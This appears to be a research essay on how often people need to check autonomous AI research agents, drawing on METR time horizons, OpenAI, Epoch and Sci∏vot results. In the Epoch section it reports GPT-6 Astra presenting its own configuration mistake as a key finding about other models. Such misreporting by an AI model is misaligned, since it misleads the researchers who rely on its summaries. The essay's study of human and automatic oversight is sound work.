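A laboratory could learn much more by running an experiment on its own staff. For a random sample of low-risk tasks, researchers would note when they wanted to step in but wait until the agent had finished. Comparing these results with those from tasks where researchers could step in as usual would show how much the interventions had helped. The laboratory could also have someone rerun a random sample of the unaided successes to find out how many were sound and how many had errors that no one had noticed.

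## How the best interval changes as agents become more reliable

The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled between March and October 2026, so a check interval that suited them in spring was probably too short by autumn. How much longer the interval should be depends on how fast the derailment rate is falling. Nobody measures the derailment rate directly, but METR's time horizons track something close to it.

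### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI models. It defines a task's length as the average time taken by the people who succeed at it. METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

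The full title of the November report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and METR has been warning about this all year. In January, METR (2026) disclosed that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its earlier set and had estimated the others. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could already do nearly all the old tasks, which left few hard ones to tell strong models apart.

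The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Check intervals would shift by a factor of only about 1.5, because their formula takes a square root.

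### What 27 hours means at other success rates

A researcher who leaves an agent alone usually wants a better than 50% chance of success. If failures occur at a constant rate, as in Ord's half-life model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task has an 80% chance of completing a task of about 8.7 hours, and a 99% chance of completing one of only 23 minutes.

Even these figures may be too optimistic. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), whereas a constant failure rate would have made it 44 minutes. The table applies three assumptions to a 27-hour horizon. The second row uses the steepness of GPT-5's curve, and the third uses the falling failure rate that Hamilton fitted to earlier agents.

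| Assumption | 80% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 h | 4.1 h | 23 min |
| METR's type of curve, as steep as GPT-5's | 4.9 h | 1.8 h | 6 min |
| Falling failure rate (shape 0.6) | 4.1 h | 1.2 h | 1.4 min |

These lengths are all in human time. The 99% column is mostly guesswork, since nobody has run enough attempts on comparable tasks to measure a 1% failure rate.

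*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also gives direct evidence that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, whereas under a constant failure rate, a 30-minute task should be clearly riskier than a 2-minute one. Fithian concludes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

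### From horizons to check intervals

Suppose the failure rate is constant within a run and halves every 3.6 months as horizons double, and that derailments account for the failures. The best check interval then doubles only about every seven months, because it grows with the square root of the horizon. This is an inference from METR's trend and the interval formula, since METR has not measured check intervals.

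The table below uses the earlier example of an agent that costs $75 an hour, works four times as fast as a person and costs $37.50 to check. The last column shows the values if the trend continues for another year.

| | March 2025 | November 2026 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (human time) | 1 h | 27 h | 272 h |
| Best check interval (agent running time) | 28 min | 3.0 h | 9.7 h |
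| Share of spending that buys useful work | 27% | 74% | 91% |
| Share of intervals that contain a derailment | 73% | 26% | 9% |

Between the first two dates, the horizon grew 27-fold and the best interval grew about sixfold. At the same rate of progress, the best interval would reach a full week in roughly three and a half more years. The horizon would then be about 78,000 hours, or nearly 40 working years, but the trend is not a reliable guide that far out.

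Several things could break the projection much sooner:

- Failures may come mainly from tasks the agent could never have done, in which case a longer horizon says little about derailments per hour.
- Agents may speed up. An agent that works twice as fast gets through twice as much human-length work per hour, and so derails twice as often per hour of running.
- The price of an hour's running may rise compared with the price of a check.
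- People may get worse at spotting mistakes as mistakes become rarer.
- Real research may differ from METR's tasks, either in how often agents fail or in how fast they improve.

METR's small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), comes closest to measuring how much human time a better model saves. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Better models reduce the human time a result requires, at least on a task with a clear score, but the figure doesn't separate time spent checking from time spent on other work.

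### Slower progress on real work

OpenAI's unaided success rates allow a rough test of the projection. If the failure rate is constant within each group of tasks, the rise in success from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks means that the failure rate fell by a factor of 1.9 in seven months. The longer tasks give almost the same factor. METR's trend would have produced a fall by a factor of about 3.8. At the pace in OpenAI's data, the failure rate halves every seven or eight months, and the best interval doubles only about every 15 months.

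With the same speed and prices as before, the October success rate implies a best interval of about 50 minutes rather than three hours. Both calculations count every task that agents did not finish alone as a derailment, which overstates how often agents derail. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes this comparison more broadly. Naam estimated METR-style horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models from their general benchmark scores, then compared them with the horizons the companies report from internal use. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

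The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of 80%. If more than a fifth of real requests are impossible, for example because the agent lacks access, it can't reach 80% on tasks of any length, however reliable it is on the rest. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. Impossible tasks don't explain the slower growth as easily, unless their share of requests is also rising.

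One likely cause is that laboratories have trained models most heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to verify.

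### Judgment on Epoch's own work

METR's new set includes some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true only if a design can pass the bar without being useful, but the higher rating still suggests that models' judgment is improving.

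Epoch tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem when an agent has to judge whether its own run is going well.

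*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such a failure in an October round of 11 tasks. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Every script had worked, so an alert for crashed jobs would not have caught the mistake, and it would have looked like a discovery to anyone who read only the summary.

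Hong and colleagues point out that a 65% score still means a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of this work. The remaining 35% may also be the hardest part. However, they had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes the test understate their progress. The leading Claude model's average rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, judgment may be improving unevenly between companies.

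### Decisions at turning points

The most detailed test of research judgment comes from *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), in which senior researchers steered agents for half a year on 26 computational projects in six fields, from robotics to cell imaging. They checked the projects several times a day and corrected any that stalled or went the wrong way. The team turned 248 of these corrections into test cases. Each case gives a model the project's files from before the correction and two plans, the agent's original and one based on the researcher's correction. Choosing the corrected plan counts as right.

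In one case, a small language model had scored zero on three groups of coding problems, and the agent planned to try a larger one. The senior researcher kept the small model and told the agent to find suitable tasks. An audit later found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text. In another case, an agent was fitting a cloth simulation with six adjustable parameters. It had fixed four of them at zero in every earlier run, without justification, and proposed a finer search over the other two. The researcher asked it to fit all six.

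| | With project files, medium effort | With only the two plans | Best result with project files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% | 37.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| People new to the project | 73.4% | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would score 50%, so four of the five models did worse than chance with access to the project files. The people were 13 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who had never seen the projects and could use an AI assistant to read the files.

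All five models scored lower with the files than without them, though for Astra the difference could be chance. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower scores to explanations in the original agent's notes. In the coding case, the agent had written that earlier checks ruled out a scoring fault, and Opus treated this as established. This supports the suggestion from the case reports that a fresh context can help, but a fresh session that is given the old notes may repeat the original agent's mistake.

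More thinking did not reliably help either. When the models reconsidered their answers, the first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302 new ones. A second review corrected 264 and introduced 305. In the coding case, Opus first chose the larger model, switched to the right plan after questioning the scoring program, and then switched back.

The scores do not estimate how often agents make bad decisions in ordinary research. Sun and colleagues kept almost only cases on which the models' answers had varied, so the test leaves out most decisions that models consistently get right or consistently get wrong. They chose the cases using answers from the same five models but not from people, which makes the comparison with people less fair. The test also includes only corrections that the team could link to an error, so it leaves out a researcher's unhelpful interventions. In one respect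 the test is too easy, because it gives the model the better plan, which an agent on its own would have to think of.

### A ceiling set by judgment

If judgment improves more slowly than coding, the best interval could stop lengthening long before METR's trend levels off. The derailment rate is the sum of two rates, one for mistakes in carrying out the work and one for bad decisions about what to do. If each causes half of derailments today and only the mistakes in carrying out the work disappear, the total rate would halve, and the three-hour interval in the worked example could lengthen to at most about 4.2 hours. If bad decisions caused only a quarter of derailments, the limit would be six hours.

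No one has measured what share of lost hours each kind of mistake causes. In the 800 logs that Fei and colleagues sorted, engineering faults made up 7.9% of the failures. If they also made up 7.9% of derailments, eliminating them would lengthen the best interval by only 4%. Better models will likely lengthen it more than that, since they also make fewer of the other mistakes, and scores from Epoch and METR suggest that models' judgment is improving.

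### Longer tasks, rarer errors and larger bills

People also respond to better agents by giving them harder work. OpenAI reports that its agents are succeeding more often and handling increasingly complex tasks. If a researcher always delegates tasks as long as the current horizon, half of them will fail without help, however good the agents become. In the worked example, a 27-hour task takes the agent just under seven hours and needs about two checks. A year later, a 272-hour task would take 68 hours and need about seven checks, so the researcher would check more times per project even though the checks would be further apart.

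Rarer errors may also be harder to spot. With the best interval for November 2026, about one check in four follows a new derailment. A year later, about one in eleven would, and someone who has found nothing wrong ten times in a row may well read the eleventh log less carefully. Suppose the derailment rate falls by three quarters, but the chance of catching a derailment at each check also falls, from 80% to 40%. The best interval would then lengthen by only 22%, whereas it would double if the chance of catching a derailment stayed at 80%. These detection rates are invented, and a research team would have to measure its own.

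The amount of compute each run uses matters just as much. If the cost of an agent's hour doubles whenever its derailment rate halves, the best interval does not change. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of agent compute a day, or about $960 an hour around the clock. Spread over ten agents, that is $96 an hour each, and the best interval stays a little under three hours. If one run used all of it, the best interval would be about 50 minutes.

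An unwatched agent can also do harm outside its task, and a lower rate of derailments does not limit how bad any one incident can be.

### Better automatic checks and disposable runs

The strongest reply to these arguments is that people don't have to do all the checking. An automatic check that catches three-quarters of derailments and uses negligible resources doubles the best interval between human checks, the same gain as seven months of METR's trend. Such checks can be simple. A test with one known correct answer would have exposed the broken scoring program, and an alert for empty answers would have drawn attention to GPT-6 Astra's output limit.

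Sun and colleagues are less hopeful. Their automatic checks and AI reviews did not reliably supply the judgment that the senior researchers did. They argue that an instruction to verify a measurement doesn't tell the agent which assumption is wrong. Adding a rule for every past failure also produces a list that models follow less and less faithfully. They suggest using their cases to train a model that scores research plans, but have not yet tested whether this would reduce the need for human intervention in new projects.

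The other reply is that the researcher can throw away a failed run and try again. This is more efficient than checking if the task is shorter than the best interval and an automatic test can identify a good result. In the worked example, the best interval is now about three hours of running time, enough for work that would take a person 12 hours. If METR's trend held for a year, the interval would rise to nearly ten hours, enough for 39 hours of human work. Many experiments that now need a check halfway through would then need none, as is already true of Karpathy's five-minute experiments.

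The automatic test is hardest to provide for the decisions in *Sci∏vot*. Rerunning the coding experiment with the same scoring program would have produced scores of zero every time, even with a larger model, which would also have cost more.
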